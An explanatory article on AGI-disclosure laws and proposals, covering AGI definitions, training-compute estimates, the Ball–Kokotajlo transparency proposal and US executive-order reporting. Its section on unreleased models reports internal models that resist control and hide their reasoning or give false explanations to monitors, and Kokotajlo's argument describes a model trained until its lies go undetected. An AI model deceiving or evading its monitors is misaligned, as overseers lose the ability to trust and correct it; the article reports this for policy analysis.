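# Laws requiring AI developers to disclose their progress toward AGI

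## What AI companies know before the public does

Laws on disclosing progress toward AGI, some in force and others only proposed, require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report on those models to the public, a government or both. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Supporters hope these laws will spread power beyond a few companies and officials and give society time to react. Critics reply that disclosure helps rivals, burdens firms and compels speech, or that it is too weak to matter. The dispute arises because frontier developers learn what a new model can do long before outsiders do, and largely decide what to tell them.

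### What counts as AGI

The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab that became Google DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel later made it popular among computer scientists. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalled proposing it as the name of a field of study. Then people began asking when AGI would arrive, which required a definition that nobody had settled.

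Legg deliberately sets a low bar for "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He reasons that many people would fail a much higher bar, yet we credit people with general intelligence. Full AGI would have to cover everything human minds can achieve, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

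Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, reserves the term "AGI" for something close to Legg's full AGI. In early 2026, he told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that a system must show all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including the ability to come up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as prove one. He added physical skill to the list and put AGI five to ten years away. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that by October he had shortened his forecast to two or three years, while still requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities.

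Legg and Hassabis have each proposed a test. Legg would start with a suite of perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a system would have to pass every one. A team with access to the system's internals would then spend a month or two looking for an ordinary cognitive task that the system can't do. Hassabis's "Einstein Test" is whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 could derive general relativity. Outsiders could not run either test on a leading company's technology without the company's help. Hassabis's test also requires a new training run, so it would show what a way of building AI can achieve, but not what the company's existing products can do.

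Other researchers define AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* takes the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard, and breaks it down using a psychological theory of human abilities. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind proposal, grades systems separately on performance and breadth rather than setting a single threshold. In September 2026, the AGI Society, a scholarly association, reviewed many such proposals in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* and concluded that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

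Two announcements prompted that review. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither defined AGI or gave a threshold for it. Legg said in the same month that it was premature to declare AGI achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

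If a statute had required companies to notify the government on reaching AGI, Brockman and Legg could honestly have filed opposite answers in the same week. A company could also declare early to get investors' attention or late to avoid a legal duty, and a court would have little basis for ruling against it.

OpenAI and Microsoft faced this difficulty in a private contract. Microsoft held certain exclusive rights until AGI arrived, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. According to terms collected by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The two companies had a strong interest in precision, and they settled on a panel and a fixed date. A legislature could copy both, but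 it would have to specify who sits on the panel.

Requiring companies to report progress avoids much of the difficulty of defining AGI. A company can publish dated test scores even if no one agrees where AGI begins, and readers can compare the scores with whichever definition they prefer. Someone still has to choose the measures, and if they choose poorly, a company could report accurately on something that has little to do with AGI.

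### From training run to release

Developers know some things about a model before it exists. A language model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it trains on text cut into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. The developer chooses roughly how many of each to use before the run starts. Together they give an estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model:

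C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI's own figure was 3.14 × 10^23. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations, about 380 times as many.

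Lawmakers like training compute as a threshold because a company can calculate it in advance and know whether a law will apply. It is a much weaker measure of progress toward AGI, because better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so for them N in the simple formula should count only that fraction. Developers also now use a good deal of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successes, and a count of the original training text leaves that compute out.

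Anyone could do the GPT-3 calculation in 2020 because OpenAI published details of how it built the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) gave the number of layers, the learning rate and the share of training text that came from each source (60% from a filtered crawl of the web, 3% from Wikipedia). It also reported results on dozens of benchmarks and discussed bias and misuse. OpenAI kept the model's weights private. The paper appeared about two weeks before the company began offering outside developers access to the model.

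Three years later OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and how its dataset was built, citing both competition and safety. The leading companies with closed models have mostly kept to that pattern. They now publish a transparency report, also called a system card, which describes a model's uses, tests and risks and can run past a hundred pages. For GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The public no longer learns how these models are made but gets a fuller account of the results. That is not obviously a bad trade for someone who wants to know how near AGI is, since the training details mainly help people who can afford to build such a model. But outsiders have to guess at the inputs, and companies usually publish a system card only when they release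 the model.

The staff training a model can test saved versions of it during training and watch its scores rise. Suppliers of chips and electricity may infer the scale of the effort, but the public normally has only rumors.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company uses the model itself, often before release and sometimes without releasing it at all. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with participants from frontier companies, government and universities. It found that researchers often begin working with new models before the public can. One company employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than a person could have built alone. At this stage,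 staff know how the model performs on real work, including where it fails. Outside testers know something about this if the company has invited them to test the model. Everyone else depends on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

This stage might also widen the gap between internal and public models. If an unreleased model speeds up research, it helps build its successor while outsiders are still using its predecessor. The faster research goes, the more progress a company can make during the same few months of testing before a launch. In the extreme case, AI systems that improve their successors would set off an intelligence explosion, a very large acceleration in progress, with few signs outside the company until late. Participants at the workshop disagreed widely about how likely that is, and some expected progress to level off. Companies also have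 a commercial reason to release their best models, since they earn little from customers who cannot use them.

Once a model is released, outsiders can test it themselves, but even then its capabilities can be hard to determine. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup. The AGI Society noted that it scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A company required to report "the capability reached" could truthfully give either number, so a useful law would have to require companies to report the test conditions along with the score.

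### Models that may never come out

Some models may never be released. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November 24 report for the news site Axios. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. According to the sources, the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to use future frontier models only internally.

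Researchers have long relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or give a false explanation to whoever is monitoring them. A customer with access only to an older model would have no way of finding this out.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts the company. The spokesperson also cited a recent model whose training Anthropic had delayed to allow for more security. Neither company disputed in its reply that the stronger models exist.

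The report relies on unnamed sources and contains no test results that readers could examine. Its claim about the gap has better support than its claims about control, because the companies have shown some of their unreleased work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. OpenAI announced in September that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, and that Astra had then formalized and verified the proof. The public learned that these stronger models existed because the companies had impressive results to announce, and companies have less reason to voluntarily disclose a containment failure.

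### What to disclose, and to whom

The rules that lawmakers have passed or proposed differ in what kind of information a company must give and who receives it. Safety practices are what a company does to test for and handle severe risks. Capabilities reached are what its models can do now, and speed of progress is how fast that is changing, including how much of the company's research is done by AI systems. Incidents are times when something went wrong. The table gives examples of what each recipient might get.

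| | The public | A government, in confidence | Auditors | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety practices** | The company's published safety framework | Security details too sensitive to print | Records showing whether staff followed the framework | Methods to copy, often to everyone's benefit |
| **Capabilities reached** | Test scores, perhaps for unreleased models too | Results of tests on weapons and hacking | Access to the model, to repeat the tests | Proof that a result is possible |
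| **Speed of progress** | Dated measures of improvement | Plans for coming training runs | Internal logs of compute and research work | An estimate of who is ahead, and by how much |
| **Incidents** | A summary, perhaps after a repair | A prompt report with technical detail | Logs and interviews with staff | A warning about faults their own models may share |

The grid includes rivals, even though no legislature intends to inform them, because they read whatever is made public and may steal some of what is not. For a government, these rivals may include foreign states. The danger of informing rivals varies considerably from row to row. A competitor that learns how a company tests for biological risks gains little it could use to overtake anyone, but one that learns which training method produced a sudden jump may save itself months of work. Test scores fall in between, since a rival can learn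 from them that something is possible but not how to do it.

Confidential reports to a government keep more information from rivals than public disclosure does, but citizens must then rely on officials to understand the reports and act on them. Auditors can examine how a company builds its models and publish only their conclusions, which helps if the company cannot choose lenient auditors or edit what they write.

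Any disclosure requirement can have an early or a late deadline. If a law requires companies to publish test scores only when they release a model, the public doesn't see those scores while the model is used only internally. A company that permanently keeps its best model in-house doesn't have to publish that model's scores at all.

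## The 2024 proposal to disclose new capabilities as companies reach them

In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed requiring AI companies to tell the public about a major new capability when they first observe it, even if the model's release is months away. The rule was one of four measures in their Time magazine article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

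Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, had just criticized SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, while Kokotajlo had supported it. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing hope that the company would handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign exit paperwork that would have stopped him from criticizing the company, although he stood to lose equity worth millions of dollars, which OpenAI later let him keep. He now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

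They explained their thinking later that year in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball doubted that anyone could write good detailed rules in the next few years and wanted companies largely to govern themselves. Kokotajlo wanted to move more decisions from companies to the government and the public. Both supported transparency, Ball because he thought better information would improve everyone's incentives, and Kokotajlo because he thought it would lead to more competent regulation later.

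### The four measures

Companies could adopt any of the four measures voluntarily, or a legislature could require them. Disclosing capabilities still in development is the measure closest to a duty to report progress toward AGI.

The measure on training goals would have companies publish the document that describes how they want a model to behave, which OpenAI calls a model spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Users can use the document to tell a fault from intended behavior. Kokotajlo was more concerned about hidden instructions. OpenAI's spec ranks the company's instructions above an app developer's, and the developer's above the user's, but no law required a company to reveal its top-level instructions. If most people came to rely on AGI for advice, only the few who wrote those instructions would know what agenda it was following.

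Companies would also publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given model will not cause a catastrophe. The safety cases would cover internal models too, and they would not need a regulator's approval. Companies could redact sensitive parts. Kokotajlo had in mind a looser standard than other industries use for safety cases. For GPT-4, he would have accepted a single paragraph arguing that the model was too weak to take over the world. A much stronger model would need many pages, including experiments to check that it was not just pretending to have the goals its developers intended. He expected public criticism to raise the standard over time.

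The last measure would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, with the text of SB 1047 as a starting point. Ball considered this essential because the scheme included no government audits. If a company ignored its own published plan, an employee could take the evidence to the government privately. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether companies would respond by getting rid of likely whistleblowers. Ball admitted he was making a bet. He guessed that about 250 people really matter at these companies, and that many of them have integrity and would be hard to replace. California has since passed whistleblower protections.

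### What would trigger a notice

A company would have to give notice when it "first observes that a novel and major capability" has appeared, as measured by its own safety framework. Ball's example was Anthropic, whose framework sorts models into AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic became convinced for the first time that a model had moved from level 2 to level 3, it would have to tell the public. The requirement works only if every company has a published framework, so Ball wanted to require that too. Most but not all frontier developers had one by late 2024.

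Using the company's own framework means a legislature doesn't have to define AGI, but it also limits the notices to capabilities the company has chosen to track. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to learn about beneficial capabilities as well as harmful ones, but safety frameworks mainly list dangers. A model could become as good as a typical lawyer or accountant without crossing any of a framework's thresholds. The company would then not have to notify anyone, even though the model was clearly a step toward AGI.

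The article also gives no deadline in days for disclosure. Test results can be ambiguous for weeks, and during that time a company could honestly say it was not yet convinced that it had reached a new capability.

The company would disclose only that its model has the capability, and could keep its method secret. Ball did not want rivals or foreign states to get companies' intellectual property, and he thought forced sharing would weaken the incentive to create it. But without scores and test conditions, outsiders would have to take the company's word that the model has the capability.

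A company could also remain anonymous by disclosing through the government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The anonymity might not last long, because the article names only four companies at the frontier and each company's framework uses its own terms. A notice that a company had reached "AI Safety Level 3", for example, would identify Anthropic. To prevent this, CAISI would have to translate notices into common terms. While the anonymity lasted, the government would know which company to question, but journalists and legislators would not.

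### A capability reached in March

A hypothetical company's framework has a threshold for models that can complete a month-long AI research project without help. Its staff find on March 3 that a new model can do this, and the company releases the model on September 15. In this example, the law allows two weeks for a notice and the company chooses anonymity.

| Date | Without the rule | With the rule |
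|---|---|---|
| **March 3:** the model crosses the threshold | The testing team and senior managers know | The same people know |
| **March 17:** the notice is due | Nobody else knows, except any outside testers the company has invited | The public knows that some company has crossed the threshold, and CAISI knows which one |
| **June:** the model does much of the company's research | More staff know, and outsiders hear rumors | The public learns nothing new unless the company crosses another threshold |
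| **September 15:** release | The public can read a system card and try the model | The public can do the same, and can probably tell which company sent the March notice |

The rule gives the public 26 weeks' warning. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued for such a head start, saying that people need more time to prepare. How much they can prepare depends on the capability. If the threshold had concerned hacking, software makers could have spent those weeks fixing flaws. No similar fix exists when a company automates its research, but legislators could summon the heads of all the frontier developers and ask each one about it. Without the notice, they would have had little reason to do so in March.

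The rule would matter more if the company decided in September to keep the model in-house. Without the rule, the public might never learn that the model existed.

### Whether disclosure spreads power

Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that if only AI companies and perhaps top officials knew about world-changing systems, the imbalance of power would be incompatible with a republic. Kokotajlo developed the argument in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

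1. A few people could hold AGI in secret.
2. They would have enormous power and make dangerous decisions, and nobody outside could check them.
3. They would have strong reasons to stay silent.
4. A legal duty to disclose would break the silence early enough to matter.
5. Disclosure would let voters, courts, legislators, researchers and rivals respond.

Therefore a duty to disclose would spread power and give society time to react.

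How secret AGI could be (premise 1) is uncertain. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that three to nine months typically passed between a frontier capability's first appearance and its announcement. He expected the gap to grow, since AGI would let a company do research with fewer people knowing about it. He said AGI would be harder to hide if training it required interactions with millions of customers. A reader who replied to *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that an isolated group could get so far ahead, and expected steadier progress and plenty of competition. The Axios report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI partly supports both sides. The companies reportedly had models far beyond their public ones, but more than two dozen people talked about it. Total secrecy therefore looks hard to maintain, but the argument only requires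 secrecy about what a model can do, which looks much easier.

One of the two parts of Premise 2 concerns power. Kokotajlo argued that dictators are limited because their soldiers belong to the wider society and may refuse an order, while leaders of an AGI project with an army of obedient AI systems would not face that limit. Ball shared the fear and described a future in which the CIA, the trading firm Jane Street and the drugmaker Moderna "have it and not you". He was less sure of the details, since small, cheap models might spread widely.

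As an example of how a company could make a bad decision, Kokotajlo imagined staff who notice that a model is sometimes dishonest and train it until they no longer catch it lying. The training may have made the model honest, or it may have taught the model to hide its lies better. He didn't trust a few people with a financial interest in moving quickly to decide which. This part of his argument is easier to accept because it assumes only poor judgment under pressure, not a desire to seize power. Unreleased models have also already harmed outsiders. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes experiments that led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. Ball and Kokotajlo's rule would not have required companies to report those attacks, since it covers capabilities and not incidents.

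Kokotajlo listed three reasons companies might stay silent (premise 3): public backlash, competitors who might race harder, and the risk that someone would shut the project down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. But companies also gain customers and prestige from announcing what they can do, and some have announced dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic stated publicly that it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was too powerful to release to the general public (Forrest, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, 2026). A legal duty to disclose would matter most for companies that are less willing to make such announcements, or at times when companies benefit more from silence.

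Whether a duty would break the silence early enough (premise 4) depends mostly on the trigger, which a company might be able to manipulate.

Premise 5 is the weakest, because people can know about a system without having the means to act on it. Legislators can pass laws, but slowly. Voters usually have to wait for an election. Courts can act only when someone brings a case under an existing law, and a notice might provide evidence for a case without making anything illegal. Researchers can't study a model that they can't use. Rival companies can act at once, since they already have the chips and staff, and they may well respond by speeding up. They might also slow down together. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports on a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which trust and transparency make a slowdown among rival AI firms possible. A notice would provide some of that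 transparency, but the firms would still need to trust each other.

Events after the Mythos announcement tested premise 5. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, the Trump administration had strongly favored innovation until then. On June 2 it issued an executive order that created a classified process for benchmarking models, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed an export restriction. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. He called this a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the June 2 order as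 proof that the administration still had little desire to regulate. That is a fair description of the order's voluntary testing program, but it doesn't describe the later restrictions well.

Disclosure brought a fast response, mostly from people who already had power. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, another podcast episode from June, Ball complained that about 20 people were improvising the policy and that 15 of them knew little about AI. The public had also heard about Mythos but had no comparable way to act on the news. Disclosure can inform many people without giving them more power, unless other laws give them access to models, a say in decisions or grounds to sue.

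### Objections to the rule

A company that writes its own framework can avoid sending a notice by changing the framework, for example by raising a threshold, making the wording vaguer or dropping the relevant test. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, told Transformer that companies were likely to break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI became highly dangerous within a few years. Kokotajlo said this had already happened on a small scale. By his account, GPT-4 was released in India in violation of OpenAI's own review procedure, and the company told no one.

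Ball answered that frameworks have to change because so much changes inside these companies in a year, and that a company should either update its framework or explain why it departed from it. If the framework is public, outsiders can see the edits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 requires an update at least once a year and whenever a company materially modifies its framework. Visible edits may embarrass a company, but the company can still raise a threshold to avoid reaching it. A stricter statute could hold each model to the framework in force when its training began, or set a few thresholds itself. Statutory thresholds would bring back some of the difficulty of defining progress that Ball and Kokotajlo had avoided.

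Another worry is that notices would feed hype or panic. A company seeking investors might want to announce, through a government agency, that it had reached a historic threshold. But hype arises without such notices, as the AGI announcements of September 2026 showed, and an anonymous notice would do little to promote the company that filed it. Penalties for false notices would further discourage exaggeration.

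Panic is harder to rule out. A notice with no detail leaves people to imagine the rest, and anonymity makes that worse. Ball and Kokotajlo argued that ignorance is also dangerous, since a misinformed public could pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted much more AI propaganda and censorship than had appeared by 2024, and Ball took this as a sign that the information environment is more robust than people understand. This is only slight evidence that people would stay calm about real news, which is not quite the same as resisting propaganda. Regular notices with test results would probably alarm people less than a single unexpected one.

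The most serious objection is that an informed government might start its own race or merge the companies into a national project. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds that the United States is already on a path of "soft nationalization", in which the state gains control of AI without taking ownership. Restrictions on release also have a commercial cost. Willison quotes Ball's argument that developers have only a few months after a release to earn back their spending before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts them.

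Kokotajlo once opposed openness for a related reason, fearing that news of AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he had decided that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out through spying. He noted that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His argument is weaker for American competitors, which can't spy on each other as a state can and might learn something useful from a notice.

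He also argued that secrecy would not keep the government out. A company close to AGI would want the president on its side, because a president who already knew about the work would treat a whistleblower as a traitor rather than a source of news. If he is right, the choice is between a government project that Congress and the public know about and a secret one. Confidential notices to officials would do little to prevent a secret project, but public notices might, because legislators could ask questions before the company and the government completed their arrangement.

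### What the authors have said since

Kokotajlo's 2025 post still recommended the measures he had proposed with Ball and went well beyond them. He wanted chief executives to declare that training AGI in secret would be wrong and to promise not to do it. Once a model reached a set score on certain benchmarks, its developer would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to all the models the company was still using internally. The company would keep its safety case up to date and invite comments on it, and employees could criticize it publicly without prior approval.

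Giving researchers access would fill part of the gap in premise 5 by letting them find faults for themselves. Kokotajlo estimated that it would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the study of safety cases and models. He accepted that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but he thought company leaders and officials would exaggerate this harm. Companies would keep their model weights secret. Even so, 10,000 users would be hard to monitor, and some might work with rivals. Kokotajlo said he was not confident in the argument and even less confident in the specific policies. In 2026 the AI Futures Project went further, with a plan to publish almost all frontier research.

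Ball worked in the White House for part of 2025 as the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan. By February 2026 he had decided that disclosure needed verification. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, asked readers to imagine that Walmart had to publish its income but that no auditors existed. Investors would have no reason to trust the number. He saw the same problem in AI. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, an activist group, The Midas Project, accused the company of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body could settle the matter. Ball proposed that private auditors under federal oversight check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. He still opposed government safety standards because he doubted that officials could design good ones. He also warned that the industry might capture the auditors,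 or that audits might become a formality.

In June 2026 OpenAI hired Ball to lead a new policy team, as Dina reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026). He now works for a company that his proposed rule would bind, though he continues to publish his own views. When he announced the move, he told The Cognitive Revolution that the public has a right to know what is happening at the frontier. He compared a society to a computer with many processors, in which everyone works on how to handle each new capability, and objected to classified testing because it leaves that work to a few officials. He also expected companies to make more of their most important decisions before releasing a model, when the 2024 rule would apply but rules that take effect only at release would not.

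In a lecture at Harvard that October, Ball said that most of the industry expects AI to become smarter than people and gradually take over the running of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry have come to terms with this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged the audience to reject the expectation. The 2024 rule covers only what models can already do, so a company could send every notice it requires without mentioning such an expectation.

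## Reports made only to the US federal government, 2023 to 2026

On October 30, 2023, a year before Ball and Kokotajlo proposed early notices to the public, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required AI companies to report only to the federal government on models they had not yet released, or even trained. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, under which companies can voluntarily show the government their models before release.

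### What Biden's order required

Section 4.2 of the order, which appeared in the Federal Register (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A company that was developing such a model, or showed an intent to develop one, had to report:

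- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attackers
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangers, and what the company had done in response

Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

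Under these duties, a company would have had to report its best model even if it planned to keep it in-house, and to report the training run before the model existed. Ball and Kokotajlo's rule would have applied later, once a company observed a new capability. But Biden's order, like most safety frameworks, was mostly about danger, so it did not require a company to report that AI systems were doing much of its research.

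Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the duty to report covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The higher figure is about 320 times the training compute of GPT-3. A cluster counted if its machines shared a data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach the model threshold in

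10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, the run would take about a month. The government would therefore have learned from reports on clusters which companies could train a covered model within weeks, whatever those companies said about their plans.

### What companies reported

Commerce assigned the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which regularly surveys defense industries. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that the government had compelled developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results".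 In October, the White House's *Key AI accomplishments* (2024) said that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters.

Neither statement named a company, counted the reports or described a test result, and little else is public. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the threshold for models was higher than all or virtually all models then in use. The companies therefore probably reported more on plans, clusters and smaller models than on finished models above the threshold. The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", but the survey is the only collection BIS described, and BIS called it a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

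The journalist Holmes (2024) filed a freedom of information request, *AI disclosures*, for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had submitted under section 4.2. He sent it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a different part of Commerce from the one that ran the survey. NIST replied, but the public page still lists the request as awaiting a response and includes no company filings.

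### The plan for quarterly reports

In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would have to email BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions about training, security and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting something, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

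A company that planned in March 2025 to start a large run that September would have told BIS by April 15, in a notice covering its plans up to October 15. If BIS sent its questions promptly, the company would have answered them by about the end of May, leaving the government more than three months to consider the run before it began. If the company had instead decided on April 20 to start a run on May 1, BIS might not have heard about it until July 15.

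The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including reinforcement learning. A company therefore could not have stayed under the compute threshold by counting only the first stage of training.

The Future of Life Institute's *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements* argued that quarterly reports were too slow for disclosing unforeseen behavior. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, wanted companies to report any such behavior within a week of discovering it. That would have brought the system closer to reporting progress, because a plan written six months earlier would miss an unexpected jump in ability.

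Cost was a weak objection to the rule. BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even at ten times that figure, a company able to pay for a training run covered by the rule could also pay for the reporting.

Commerce never finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists it as a proposal in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked Biden's order, along with many others, on January 20, 2025, as the law firm Wiley explained in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025).

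### Objections to using the Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to expand industry for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it to stockpile minerals, speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and order ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. At a U.S. House hearing, one member complained that Biden had used emergency powers to regulate AI differently from other technologies, although Congress had "wisely" not authorized the administration to do so.

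Mehra (2025) made the legal case in detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief. She argued that the act exists to secure goods the country needs for its defense, whereas AI was not in short supply and the reports seemed designed to inform future regulation. She expected courts to look for a clear link between the order and the act's purposes, as a federal appeals court had done with a Clinton order on government contracts. They might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of great economic or political significance.

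The act lets the president obtain information from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer it and to study whether US industry can support the national defense. Mehra quotes this clause, although it is a difficulty for her argument. She replied that the discretion extends only as far as the act's purposes. BIS had tried to meet that objection in its 2024 proposal by arguing that the military's suppliers would need these models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building them and how reliable and secure they were.

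I think BIS had the better of this on most of what section 4.2 covered.

 

Mehra criticized the order's broad concerns about discrimination and lost jobs, but section 4.2 required no information about either. Weapons-related tests and the security of model weights have an obvious connection to defense. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to a narrower order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her argument is stronger against permanent quarterly reports, which look more like regulation than an industry survey. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

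### Trump's order on cyber capabilities

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns one kind of capability, which is what a model can do in cyberattack and cyberdefense. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
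2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

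Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The 30 days are counted back from when partners get access, not from public release. A company could follow every step and still let its partners use the model for months before releasing it to the public.

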